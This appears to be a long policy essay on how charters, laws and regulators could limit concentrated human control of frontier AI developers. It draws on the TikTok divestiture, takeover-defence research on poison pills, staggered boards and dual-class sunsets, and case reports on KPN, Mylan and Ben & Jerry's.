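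The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data and decides what content to remove. TikTok's global business still handles advertising, e-commerce and marketing in the United States, and its chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the venture's seven board seats. Two shareholders in competing companies sued in March 2026, claiming that ByteDance still owns the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which would be the kind of cooperation Congress prohibited (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026). A letter from Senator Markey's office also describes a continuing operational relationship, and objects that four months after the deal the venture had released little information about its safeguards.

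Trump had already determined in September 2025 that the plan met both parts of the test. ByteDance had to meet the numerical part exactly, because anyone could check it. The part about operational relationships depended on Trump's judgment, and he wanted the deal to succeed.

That judgment is difficult to challenge because only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear a case, and a challenger must file within 90 days of the decision. If the 90 days began with the September order, they ended on 24 December 2025, before the new venture existed. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the shareholders' case, arguing that they had filed too late and had no right to sue (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*).

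A related 2022 law bans TikTok from federal government devices, along with successor apps from any entity "owned by ByteDance", but doesn't specify what percentage counts as owned. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a July opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concluded that "owned" means a controlling stake, so the ban no longer applied. It argued that nobody would call a small investor the owner of Meta, and that the 2024 law treats foreign ownership as control only at 20% or more.

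The argument has two weak points. First, the 2024 law also covers companies that a foreign owner directs in some other way, so a stake below 20% doesn't prove a lack of control. Second, the opinion quotes a court's view that people may see a company's largest shareholder as its owner, and ByteDance's stake is larger than any of the three managing investors' stakes. The opinion treats those three as the owners by adding their stakes together.

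Vought (2026), the president's budget director, lifted the TikTok ban on 10 August in *Rescission of M-23-13*. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that Congress banned TikTok by name and that users never had to download a new app. The executive branch had interpreted a restriction on its own conduct. A developer's board would be in the same position if it could decide what "control" meant in a trigger that restrained it.

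### Licences that need consent before control changes

In some industries, the law avoids this kind of shutdown by requiring approval before a buyer takes control. Section 184 of the Atomic Energy Act forbids any direct or indirect transfer of control over a nuclear plant's licence without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act, a buyer can take control of a company with a broadcasting licence only if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that the transfer serves the public interest.

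While the regulator considers the application, the old owner keeps running the plant or station, so delay mainly hurts the buyer and the public loses nothing. If officials instead halt the business after a takeover, users lose the service at once and have good reason to press for its return. The regulator can also require information as a condition of approval, whereas an official who suspects that a takeover has already happened may have to sue to get that information.

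The hedge fund Standard General's attempt to buy the television company Tegna for $8.6 billion shows how much power this gives the regulator. In February 2023 the FCC's staff sent the deal to a judge for a hearing that was likely to last longer than the buyer's financing. The companies abandoned the merger in May, though the FCC had never formally refused it. The fund's manager, Soo Kim, sued over what he called a racist conspiracy to kill the deal, but the case was dismissed and an appeals court upheld the dismissal (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Won't Revive Standard General's FCC Bias Suit*). Tegna's stations stayed on the air throughout. But a regulator who can block a purchase by delaying it could also favour a politically friendly buyer.

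TikTok shows how intervening late can disrupt more people. In 2017 ByteDance bought Musical.ly, an app it later merged into TikTok, but the US government did not order it to undo the purchase until August 2020. By 2025 the same demand affected 170 million people. If ByteDance had needed consent in 2017, a refusal would have disrupted users very little.

Prior approval works only when there is a transaction to approve. It would cover a fund that wanted to buy 30% of OpenAI, but it might not cover four of Anthropic's founders who began voting together, or a chief executive who gradually filled a guardian body with allies. AI developers also have no general operating licence to which Congress could attach an approval requirement. Congress would have to create a licence, or simply require consent for large purchases of a developer's shares. A company could write a similar rule into its charter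 and give its guardian body the power of consent.

A halt is still useful as a penalty for a buyer who ignores the approval rule. The sample clause's 60-day stop on new training runs is such a penalty, because a holder can avoid it by getting consent first.

### Four ways to halt an AI developer

For TikTok, a halt meant the loss of one service. For an AI developer, a rule could separately stop training models, releasing them, serving them to customers, and storing and moving their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

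| Halt | Who carries it out | Cost to users | How fast it can be reversed | Whether a controller could ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new training runs | Engineers and data-centre operators | Little at first; better models arrive later | Hours or days, if the chips are still available | Fairly easily at a developer with its own data centres and obedient staff |
| No new releases | Product staff, app stores and cloud companies | Improvements and fixes arrive later | About a day | Hard to do in public, but in-house use can continue |
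| No service to customers | Hosting companies, app stores and the developer's own staff | Immediate loss of the models and of products built on them | Hours for the service, much longer for lost customers | Hard if outside hosts face penalties, easier with its own data centres |
| No moving of weights | Security staff and data-centre operators | Little, unless demand requires new data centres | At once, but a leaked copy can't be recalled | An insider with enough access could copy them |

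A halt on training disrupts users the least relative to what it prevents. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips for training at $2 an hour each. Leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $288 million over 60 days, and less if the developer used them to serve customers. Training software regularly saves its progress, so a run that had to stop could resume from the last saved copy.

Enforcement would be harder because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding good results, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. A data-centre operator who saw only power consumption might not be able to tell the two apart. Enforcing the rule would require inspectors with access to the developer's records, or staff willing to report a violation.

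A halt on releases could make concentrated control worse. If a rule stopped the developer from releasing a new model but allowed in-house use, whoever controls the developer would have the exclusive access that makes Forethought's coup scenarios possible. Halting only releases makes sense when the danger is a faulty model, but a halt meant to guard against a dangerous owner would have to cover internal use as well.

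Stopping service to customers would do the most immediate damage, and it would also leave the controller free to use the models internally. A company that had built its software on one developer's models might need weeks to switch to another. The TikTok law required the app to give users their data on request before the prohibition began. A rule for AI could provide a notice period and exempt essential users such as hospitals, but the controller could use every exemption to argue for keeping the service running.

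The TikTok law's penalties on hosts would also work better against Anthropic and OpenAI, which rent much of their computing power from other companies, than against Google and SpaceX's xAI. Those two run large data centres of their own, so the people who would have to switch off the machines work for the controller.

A freeze on moving model weights suits a hostile takeover best, because it stops a new owner from sending the model abroad or to another company while a court reviews the purchase. The Dutch government used a comparable freeze on assets at the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025. A freeze on weights would be much stronger if copying them required two digital keys and someone outside the controller's chain of command held one. It has to begin before the buyer takes over, because a later freeze can't bring back a copy that has already been sent.

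The most sensible combination for a control trigger is therefore a freeze on weights and a short halt on new training runs. Customers would barely notice either. But the controller would still be in charge of the existing models, so the rule would also have to shift votes or board seats to someone else.

### Whether a halt helps rivals or rewards a hostile buyer

One objection to any halt is that competitors will keep working. A complete stop of 60 days could reduce a developer's three-month lead over its nearest rival to one month, and a developer only one month ahead would fall behind. The loss could be larger if each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

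A narrower halt would set the developer back less, because researchers could continue their experiments and finish training runs already under way. How much the remaining setback matters depends on who benefits. Losing the lead to a company with an independent board might be acceptable if it restrains a dangerous owner, but if a developer that one person controls took the lead, the world could end up with more concentrated power than before. Silicon UK's *TikTok Returns To Apple, Google Stores In US* describes a small version of this problem, in which the shutdown prompted thousands of TikTok users to move to RedNote, another Chinese app.

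A law that gave every frontier developer the same trigger would keep customers and talent from moving to a company without one. It would not help a developer whose trigger had fired, or bind developers in other countries. The risk of losing customers and talent to rivals is therefore a strong objection to long halts, but a much weaker one to a freeze on weights, which hardly slows research.

Critics can also object that a hostile buyer might cross the threshold on purpose and demand payment to go back below it, as Trilogy tried to do at Selectica. If a halt cost a developer $50 million a day and lasted until the buyer sold, the developer's losses and the buyer's bargaining power would grow every day. A 60-day limit on the halt would cap the loss at $3 billion, so the developer would have no reason to pay more than that.

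The threshold also affects the buyer's costs. A majority of the votes in a company worth $800 billion could cost more than $400 billion, and nobody would spend that to extract $3 billion. A 5% threshold is much riskier because the stake would cost only $40 billion. If the halt cut the share price by 5%, the buyer would lose $2 billion on the shares but could still profit from a $3 billion payment. The buyer might also have bet on the fall with derivatives.

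Property trusts offer a better solution than bargaining over the threshold. If the excess shares passed automatically to an independent trustee, the buyer would no longer control when the halt ended and would have no excess shares to sell back to the developer. As with other ownership caps, shares issued before the rule might be exempt.

An existing controller could also apply pressure by letting the halt begin and waiting for customers to demand an exception. This would work best if the halt stopped service, because millions of people would then have a reason to take the controller's side. The controller would get much less public support from a halt that customers hardly noticed.

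## Statistical studies of takeover defences, sunsets and contingent control

Economists have measured the effects of takeover defences since the mid-1980s, mostly in two ways. Event studies compare the change in a company's share price around an announcement with the change expected from the wider market's movement. If a share normally moves in line with the market but falls 2% on a day when the market falls 1.5%, its abnormal return is −0.5%. Other studies compare companies with and without a defence using Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Both methods measure gains and losses to investors and leave out harm to anyone else.

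### Early studies of poison pills

The first event studies found small losses. Malatesta and Walkling's *Poison Pill Securities* (1988) covered 132 companies that announced pills between December 1982 and March 1986. Their shares fell by a statistically significant 0.9% or so relative to the market. Ryngaert's *The effect of poison pill securities on shareholder wealth* (1988) followed up a study of 245 pills by the SEC's Office of the Chief Economist, *The Effects of Poison Pills on the Wealth of Target Shareholders* (1986). Eldar and Wittry's literature review in *Crisis Poison Pills* (2020) reports that Ryngaert found no significant effect overall for 1982 to 1986. Prices fell 0.34% at companies with no other news at the time, and 1.51% at companies that were rumoured takeover targets.

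These figures are hard to interpret because investors also learn something about the board when it adopts a pill. The board may expect a bid, which is good news for shareholders, or it may intend to refuse every bid, which is bad news. The price change reflects both possibilities as well as the effect of the pill itself.

Comment and Schwert (1995), in *Poison or Placebo*, studied takeovers as well as prices and concluded that pills, control-share laws like Indiana's and business-combination laws like Delaware's section 203 had not systematically deterred takeovers, although 87% of exchange-listed companies were covered by at least one of them. In their sample of pills from 1984 to 1991, shares in rumoured targets fell by 2.1%, but Comment and Schwert's 1993 working paper linked pills and control-share laws to higher prices for shareholders who sold in a takeover. However, so many companies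 were covered that few unprotected ones remained for comparison.

### The pill every board has in reserve

Even those few companies had some protection, because a board without a poison pill can adopt one overnight. Researchers call this a shadow pill. In *The Contestability of Corporate Control*, Coates argued that pill studies had wrongly assumed that adopting a pill changes how vulnerable a company is.

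A model in Cremers, Litov and colleagues (2022), *Shadow Pills, Visible Pill Policy, and Firm Value*, makes the problem precise. Let v be the chance that a pill is legally valid, and c the fraction of its protection that a board without one could get by adopting it when a bidder appears. A company with a pill has protection v and a company without one has vc, so adoption adds only

v − vc = v(1 − c)

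If v is 0.9 and c is 0.95, the two companies have protection of 0.9 and 0.855. A study comparing them measures the effect of a 0.045 difference in protection rather than the effect of pills.

Later studies nevertheless found that companies with poison pills were worth less. Cremers and Ferrell (2014), using data from 1978 to 2006, put the gap at 5%, and at up to 16% in some versions of their analysis. Catan (2016), in *The Insignificance of Clear-Day Poison Pills*, followed more than 2,100 companies from 1996 to 2014 to study pills that boards had adopted before any particular threat. He found the same gap, but companies' value had dropped sharply two to three quarters before adoption and was stable afterwards, so the fall in value had apparently prompted boards to adopt the pills.

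Catan also looked at companies that gave up their pills. In 2004 the voting adviser Institutional Shareholder Services began recommending votes against directors who adopted or renewed a pill in advance. Over 90% of companies kept their pill until its scheduled expiry, and more than 70% of those then let it lapse. Because boards had chosen the expiry dates years earlier, the timing had little to do with how the company was doing. Giving up the pill did not raise a company's value. These companies still had shadow pills, so Catan's results do not show that pills are harmless.

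Martijn Cremers, who co-wrote the 2014 study, now accepts that reverse causality can explain the gap. Cremers and colleagues studied state laws that made poison pills easier to defend in court. These laws strengthen visible and shadow pills alike. Between 1992 and 2012, Tobin's Q rose 4–5% at companies incorporated in states that passed such a law, relative to similar companies elsewhere. The gain was larger at innovative companies with many intangible assets, perhaps because a stable company can commit to long projects. But an earlier wave of the same laws, from 1986 to 1990, had no significant effect on value, which is a reason to doubt the size of the later effect.

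The pandemic gave boards a more specific reason to adopt pills. At least 73 US companies announced one between March and June 2020, after share prices had collapsed. Eldar and Wittry analysed 53 of these pills. The average threshold was about 12%, and 73% of the pills were due to last less than a year. Share prices rose after the announcements. The largest rise, 12.7% on the day, was at nine companies that the crisis had hit hard and where an investor had been building a stake. Eldar and Wittry acknowledge that nine companies are too few for much confidence. Investors' approval also doesn't settle whether a pill is lawful. Williams adopted its 5% pill during the same wave, and McCormick later struck it down.

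A frontier AI developer without a poison pill could therefore still adopt one as soon as a hostile buyer appeared. Adding an ownership cap or a sunset to the charter normally needs a shareholder vote, so there is a real difference between companies that have one and companies that don't.

### Staggered boards

*The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian, 2002) examined 92 hostile bids from 1996 to 2000. It found that a poison pill is hard to defeat when the target has an "effective" staggered board, which a bidder can't get around by adding seats or removing directors early. These boards raised a target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61% and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34% to 14%. No bidder in the sample won control of an effective staggered board through elections. Target shareholders earned 8–10% less in the nine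 months after the bid than they would have without the staggered board. The sample includes only actual bids, so it omits potential bidders who never tried.

Economists agree much less about how staggered boards affect the value of companies that aren't facing a bid. Bebchuk and Cohen (2005) found lower values at companies with staggered boards. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) followed companies from 1978 to 2015 as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. They found no sign that adoption reduced value, and some sign that it raised value at innovative companies. Amihud, Schmid and Solomon (2017) found no significant effect in either direction. Causation is hard to establish in all three studies because companies choose their board structure for reasons that may also affect their value.

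Massachusetts partly removed that difficulty in 1990 by imposing staggered boards on companies incorporated there. Daines, Li and Wang (2021) found that these companies' value, research spending and patents rose afterwards, mainly at the innovative ones. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but it comes from one state with an unusual concentration of technology companies.

Bannerman reports that almost nine in ten newly listed companies in one survey still chose a staggered board. In a separate group that Jenkins (2025) describes, about 10% (15 companies) had since dropped theirs. Only three did so through a sunset in their charters, and management proposed the change at the other 12.

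Anthropic's staggered board would take effect only once most of the founders had gone. Judging by the 2002 figures, it would then probably be a strong obstacle to a bidder, especially combined with a poison pill. But the later studies found benefits mostly at young, innovative companies, and Anthropic may no longer be young or innovative by then.

### State takeover laws

In 1988, federal judges upheld Delaware's Section 203 partly because its exemption for buyers who reach 85% in one transaction seemed to leave hostile bidders a meaningful chance of success. In *Is Delaware's Antitakeover Statute Unconstitutional?*, Subramanian, Herscovici and Barbetta (2010) examined hostile bids for Delaware companies from 1988 to 2008 and found no bidder who had used the exemption against the board's wishes.

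A bidder facing a pill could not have bought 85% whatever section 203 allowed, so the pill may explain the whole result, and the finding doesn't prove that the statute stopped anyone. Still, the 85% exemption looked achievable as written, as did selling TikTok within 270 days. The drafter of a control trigger should therefore check whether any holder could meet the conditions of an exemption or reset before relying on it.

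Many economists have treated state takeover laws as natural experiments. They compare companies incorporated in a state that passed a law with companies elsewhere, before and after the law, and attribute the difference to weaker takeover pressure. This assumes that the law made takeovers harder and that nothing else changed at the same time. Both assumptions are doubtful, because boards already had poison pills and most of the laws were passed within about five years, so a recession or a change in the credit market could easily look like an effect of the law. Baker (2021) ran a series of sensitivity checks on the standard method and found little evidence that the laws consistently affected common measures of company performance.

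The criticism also applies in part to the 4–5% gain that Cremers and colleagues found, because their method compares states in a similar way. They chose the years after 1992 partly to avoid a period when Delaware court rulings had made the legal status of pills uncertain.

### How often sunsets occur and take effect

Supervoting shares have become much more common at new companies. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 US listings with more than one class of shares out of 90 in 2025, or 41.1%, compared with an average of 10.3% since 1980. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, put the 2025 share at about 35%, using a narrower sample that leaves out a common tax-driven structure. The share is much lower among established companies, at 7% of the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized US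 companies, according to Minerva Analytics' *Minerva DCSS Briefing Selected Highlights* (2025).

*Sunrise, Sunset* (Winden, 2018) has the most detailed count of the clauses that end such structures, based on the charters of 139 US companies. A company can have several of these clauses.

| Clause | What sets it off | Companies with it | Cases in which it ended the structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
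| Time-based | A set number of years after listing | 25 | 4 |
| Dilution | Supervoting shares fall below a set fraction of all shares | 48 | 1 |
| Divestment | Supervoting shares, or the founder's holding, fall below a set number or a fraction of the original holding | 19 | None reported |
| Founder departure | The founder stops managing the company | 3 | None reported |

The five cases are Rockwell Automation, Texas Roadhouse, Groupon and MaxLinear, whose time limits ran out, and Yelp, whose supervoting shares fell below 10% of the total in 2016. They are evidence that a charter can take votes away from insiders on schedule. Most of the time limits were recent and had years to run, so the low numbers don't mean that the clauses fail. Winden also left out most companies that had since been bought or delisted, so the count probably misses some cases.

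Many sunset clauses are weaker than they look. Winden judged that 74 of the 139 companies had no effective sunset, including some with thresholds so low that the sunset would hardly ever take effect. At Forest City, a property company, the supervoting shares had to fall below 1% of their original number before the sunset applied. RingCentral's seven-year limit didn't apply to a holder who kept at least half of their original supervoting shares. *Dual Class* (2025), a summary of Minerva's research, reports that almost four-fifths of 259 US companies had at least one sunset. That suggests sunsets have become more common, though it doesn't show how many would work.

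Founder-departure clauses were the rarest type. The investment bank Moelis had one that took effect if its founder stopped working mainly for the company, and another if he was convicted of certain crimes. CarGurus and Hamilton Lane ended their structures when the founders left all their posts. Anthropic's clause, which takes effect only if five of seven founders leave, is much more lenient than any of these.

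Triggers based on ownership are routine at companies that private equity firms take public. Freshfields surveyed five years of these listings and found that 77% required a supermajority to amend the charter once the private equity firm's voting power fell below a set level. The firm's rights to call meetings and to act without a meeting typically lapsed at a threshold too. Lawyers therefore know how to write rules that change a company's governance when a holding crosses a threshold. But these rules take effect when a controlling owner sells, not when someone gains control, and they make the charter harder to change just as control passes to other shareholders.

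### Dual-class companies as they age

Researchers who follow dual-class companies over time mostly find that investors value the structure early and dislike it later. Adams and Ferreira review the two main studies. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class ones. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average Tobin's Q of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for their matches, a premium of about 14%. The premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh. Only companies whose founder-managers were younger than 49 had a premium at listing.

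The later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' votes and their economic stake had widened. On average, this gap grew from 15 to 23 percentage points over eight years as insiders sold shares but kept control. Anthropic's gap is far larger, at roughly 38 points. Its founders can cast about 63% of the general vote, counting options, if they all vote together, but they own only about a quarter of the main class. If they give away 80% of their shares as pledged, the gap grows to about 48 points.

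Kim and Michaely (2019) reached similar conclusions with 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. Young ones traded about 9% above comparable single-class companies, and the premium disappeared with age. When mature companies announced plans to merge their share classes, their shares rose 4.4%, while young companies' shares didn't react. Neither study proves that the share structure causes the decline, because founders choose when to adopt it and give it up. For example, investors' enthusiasm for a company might produce both a high price and generous terms for its founder.

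In Ritter's data, technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by an average of 18.6 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4. Lichtenberg (2026) cites these numbers alongside Anthropic's listing in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. But the 18.6-point average covers only 309 companies since 1980, and a few enormous successes can raise it a lot. Outside technology, dual-class companies trailed comparable stocks by 12.1 points.

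### The dispute over mandatory sunsets

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that a founder's control becomes more dangerous with time. The founder's skills may stop suiting the company, and a founder who sells shares bears less of the cost of bad decisions. They favour a time limit on this control that shareholders unconnected to the founder could vote to extend. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, has asked stock exchanges to require a limit of seven years.

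Critics reply that a fixed date is arbitrary. If investors fear that a founder will sell most of the shares or pass the votes to someone else, the charter can name those events. A fixed date would end a good founder's control as well as a bad one's.

Kim and Michaely's data weaken this reply. About two-thirds of the dual-class companies had a sunset, but most of the clauses depended on a sale or transfer that the controller could decide not to make. Only 15% of the companies that listed between 1994 and 2015 had merged their share classes by the end of the period. A holder can avoid crossing an ownership threshold but can't avoid a sunset set for a fixed date. The founder-departure clause falls in between, because a founder can delay retirement but not death.

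Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, question whether founders stay in charge as long as both sides assume. They matched 79 dual-class companies that listed between 2002 and 2020 with similar single-class ones, all backed by venture capital. Half of the dual-class chief executives had left within 5.6 years, compared with 4.4 years at the single-class companies, because buyers acquired twice as many of the single-class companies. Excluding these acquisitions, about 7% of chief executives left each year in both groups. Most dual-class chief executives had left well before any time-based sunset took effect.

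This evidence favours a trigger tied to a founder's departure, but a founder who steps down as chief executive can keep their voting power. Logan Green stepped down as Lyft's chief executive four years after its listing and became chair of its board. The sample is also small, and one company can differ greatly from the average, as Mark Zuckerberg's tenure at Meta shows.

The 7% rate gives a rough idea of how long Anthropic's founders might keep their majority. If each of the seven had an independent 7% chance of leaving every year, it would take about 14 years for the chance of a fifth departure to reach 50%. Founders who are not chief executives may leave at a different rate, and friends may leave together, so the figure could be much lower or higher. But 14 years is longer than the seven to ten years most time-based sunsets allow.

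*Riding off into the Sunset* reports that recently listed companies with a sunset outperformed both single-class companies and dual-class companies without one. Companies whose sunset was tied to the founder's death, incapacity or departure did especially well. To separate cause from effect, the paper predicts sunset adoption from founders' cultural traits and the use of Silicon Valley law firms. This method works only if neither factor is otherwise related to performance, but leading law firms probably attract better companies.

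Governments have rarely forced companies to give up supervoting shares, so there is little evidence on compulsory sunsets. Belgium did so in 1934. Four years earlier, dual-class companies had made up half of its stock market by value. Moortgat and colleagues (2025), whose work Adams and Ferreira summarise, found that share prices rose at companies that had added the structure after they were founded and fell slightly at those that had been dual-class from the start. Investors seem to have minded the structure less when they knew about it before buying.

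Founders are least likely to accept a sunset when they can easily raise money elsewhere. In Aggarwal and colleagues' (2022) study of nearly 6,000 US listings from 1994 to 2019, founders kept more control when private capital was plentiful, and founder-controlled companies were less likely to have time or ownership sunsets. OpenAI's $122 billion private round suggests that the leading AI developers have had unusually strong bargaining power. Voluntary sunsets are therefore least likely at the companies where limiting control would matter most.

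### Control that follows performance

Venture capital contracts come closest to the theory in which control moves automatically when a signal changes. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies, mostly in the 1990s. The contracts allocated votes, board seats and claims on profits separately, and often made them depend on the company's results. For example, investors might gain enough votes or seats to take control if the company missed an earnings target, while the founder kept or regained control if it did well.

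The investors controlled the board in about a quarter of the cases and the founders in about one in seven. In the rest, neither side had a majority, and outside directors had the deciding votes. Almost all of the contracts converted the investors' special shares into ordinary ones if the company went public at a high enough price. This control trigger weakens powerful holders, and investors accept it because they can then sell their shares at a profit.

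The study describes contract terms but does not measure how often they took effect or whether companies did better because of them. The 14 firms also supplied their own contracts, so other firms may have used different terms. Still, experienced investors evidently regard performance-based control as workable, at least when a court can check the performance measure.

Venture contracts give a founder more control as the company succeeds, because success is evidence that the founder is good at making money. Copying this measure to a frontier AI developer would be a mistake, because commercial success there usually means more capable models, which make it more dangerous for one person to be in control. A trigger meant to protect the public might need to tighten as revenue or computing power grew.

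### What share prices leave out

A share price reflects harm to outsiders only if the company expects to pay for it. Suppose a trigger cuts the chance of a $100 billion loss to the public by one percentage point, which is worth $1 billion. Suppose it also lowers the value of an $800 billion developer by 0.1%, which costs shareholders $800 million. Society gains $200 million overall, but an event study would record only the shareholders' loss. A rise in the share price would also be poor evidence of safety, because investors might welcome a rule that let a founder take greater risks with other people's lives.

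The studies can still help estimate what a trigger would cost investors. The average effects of poison pills on share prices are mostly below 1%, and the disputed effects of staggered boards and state laws are a few per cent in either direction. These figures don't support the claim that limits on control necessarily ruin a company. They also don't cover a trigger that halts a company's work, since none of the defences did that.

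Size also limits the comparison. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $1.77 trillion, and Adams and Ferreira report that Musk owns about 42% of the economic rights and controls more than 80% of the votes. The hostile bids of the 1990s involved companies that a rival could afford to buy. Very few buyers could afford a leading AI developer, so historical takeover rates probably overstate the danger from outsiders, and they do not measure the danger from insiders.

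More data won't solve this soon, because there are so few frontier developers. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 3% a day, the average for 132 companies has a standard error of about 0.26%, small enough to detect a 0.9% loss. For five AI developers, the standard error would be about 1.3%. A trigger would have to change their value by roughly 2.7% on average for an event study to reliably distinguish its effect from chance. For a company worth $800 billion, that is more than $21 billion.

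## Case reports: what happened when protective powers were used

Five company crises between 2013 and 2026 show how owners, staff and governments respond once somebody has used a protective power and control has moved. They happened at a Dutch telephone company, a drug maker, an ice cream brand, OpenAI and a chipmaker. In all five, people chose to act, so none directly tests an automatic rule.

### KPN: half the votes for six cents each

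KPN, the former Dutch state telephone company, gave a protective foundation an option in 1994 that could halve every other shareholder's voting power. Under Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Option Agreement Preference Shares B*, the foundation can subscribe for as many new preference shares as there are shares already issued, minus one. Each carries one vote. If there are N ordinary shares and the foundation takes N − 1 preference shares, someone who owns a fraction b of the ordinary shares has

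bN / (2N − 1)

of the votes, which is almost exactly b/2.

The foundation has to pay only a quarter of the shares' nominal value, the small face value a company assigns to each share. In 2013 this was €0.24, so each vote cost the foundation six cents when an ordinary share cost more than €2. The whole block cost about €255 million. Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Agreements with KPN* explains that the foundation has a financing arrangement for this purpose and earns a modest, interest-like dividend on what it has paid. The option therefore reduces the other shareholders' share of the votes but costs them very little money, whereas an American poison pill reduces both the voting share and the wealth of the buyer alone.

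The foundation used its option against América Móvil, the Mexican company of the billionaire Carlos Slim, which had been KPN's largest shareholder since June 2012. On 9 August 2013 América Móvil announced that it would offer €2.40 a share for the rest of KPN. The foundation's five directors, all independent of KPN, exercised the option on 29 August. In its statement that day (Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN, 2013), the foundation objected mainly that América Móvil had submitted its offer document to the regulator without first negotiating commitments on jobs, strategy and vital public interests.

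| Holder | Votes before | Votes after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| América Móvil | 29.8% | 14.9% |
| Other ordinary shareholders | 70.2% | 35.1% |
| Foundation | None | 50%, minus one vote |

To win a majority, América Móvil would now have needed every ordinary share. It dropped its bid on 16 October, 48 days after the foundation acted. According to RTTNews' *America Movil Not To Proceed With $9.6 Bln Buyout Offer For KPN* (2013), América Móvil blamed the foundation, while KPN complained that the bidder had refused to raise its price. KPN's shares closed that day at €2.43, slightly above the offer, so the bid might have failed anyway.

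The foundation asked KPN on 10 November to cancel the preference shares. Shareholders agreed in January, and KPN completed the cancellation on 21 March, less than seven months after the foundation exercised its option (KPN, 2014). The contract alone did not guarantee such a quick cancellation, because it lets the foundation demand a shareholder vote on cancellation only after two years, or sooner if it has to repay its loan. The foundation moved faster because its directors think KPN's management shouldn't be able to ignore a shift in shareholder power for long, a view they set out in Foundation Preference Shares B KPN's *Policy of the Foundation*.

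América Móvil kept its stake, but the foundation could still defend KPN. On the day of the cancellation, the Dutch regulator's register, AFM's *Stichting Preferente Aandelen B KPN* (2014), listed an option over 4.27 billion shares. The contract also has a sensible safeguard against a captured board, because KPN can end the agreement only if the option has not been exercised and must give three months' notice, which gives the foundation time to exercise the option first.

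The foundation's independence is less certain. Telecompaper's *KPN foundation to give up controlling stake* (2013) relays a newspaper reconstruction in which the government pressured the foundation's directors, who worried about foreign control of the emergency number. If that is accurate, officials influenced a takeover without using any power of their own.

### Mylan: the same option against a different bidder

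Mylan, a maker of generic drugs, had moved its legal home to the Netherlands and could use the same defence. Covington's *The Dutch Poison Pill* (2015) explains that shareholders had given the necessary approval before the public received any shares, so the board didn't need another vote when a bidder appeared. Mylan signed an option agreement with a foundation on 3 April 2015. Its competitor Teva proposed a takeover on 21 April.

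By June 2015, Teva had bought 4.61% of Mylan, enough to bring a case in the Enterprise Chamber, the Amsterdam court that hears disputes about how companies are run (Teva, 2015). The foundation exercised its option on 23 July and received 488 million preference shares, which carried just under half of the votes and reduced Teva's voting power to about 2.3%. The foundation cited the hostile approach and, according to Drug Store News' *Dutch foundation exercises full call option on Mylan shares* (2015), the damage a merger might do to competition. It also wanted to make its position clear before Mylan's shareholders voted on Mylan's proposed purchase of Perrigo, another drug company.

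Teva withdrew four days later. *Mylan’s Successful Takeover Defense Against Teva’s $40 Billion Hostile Bid* (2015), by Mylan's lawyers at Cravath, presents the withdrawal as a victory, but Teva announced the same day that it had agreed to buy Allergan's generics business instead. The foundation's move may have made the Allergan deal more attractive, though Teva can't have negotiated such a large purchase in four days. Mylan's shareholders lost a possible sale at a high price, and their shares fell more than 10% that day.

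In September 2015 the foundation told Mylan that the threat was over and asked it to cancel the preference shares. Shareholders approved this in January 2016, and the cancellation took effect in March.

These two cases are the best examples of a defence that was both strong and reversible. Both foundations had a narrow task and could tell when it was finished. An AI developer could give its guardian body a similar option, which would also work against insiders. If the guardian body used the option, it would hold half of all votes, and a founder with 60% would drop to 30%.

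Giving the trust extra votes by issuing it new shares would not work at Anthropic without a change to the charter. New shares can't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the votes, so the trust would gain influence only from the other shareholders. The charter would have to exclude the trust's new shares when calculating the founders' votes.

### Ben & Jerry's: a mission board without control of the business

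The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had a much broader task and weaker powers. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes the arrangement Unilever accepted when it bought the company in 2000. Independent directors held nine of the 11 board seats and chose their own successors. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and could block the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive.

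The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. Then, on 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, because the independent directors objected to sales in the West Bank. Against the directors' wishes, the chief executive added a promise that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The chief executive controlled the company's website, so the directors had to send their objection to NBC.

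Within a year, at least six US states had told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger had sued. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion soon after the announcement. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever had also published disappointing results that week, and in early 2022 investors disliked its failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business, so nobody knows how much of the loss was due to the ice cream dispute.

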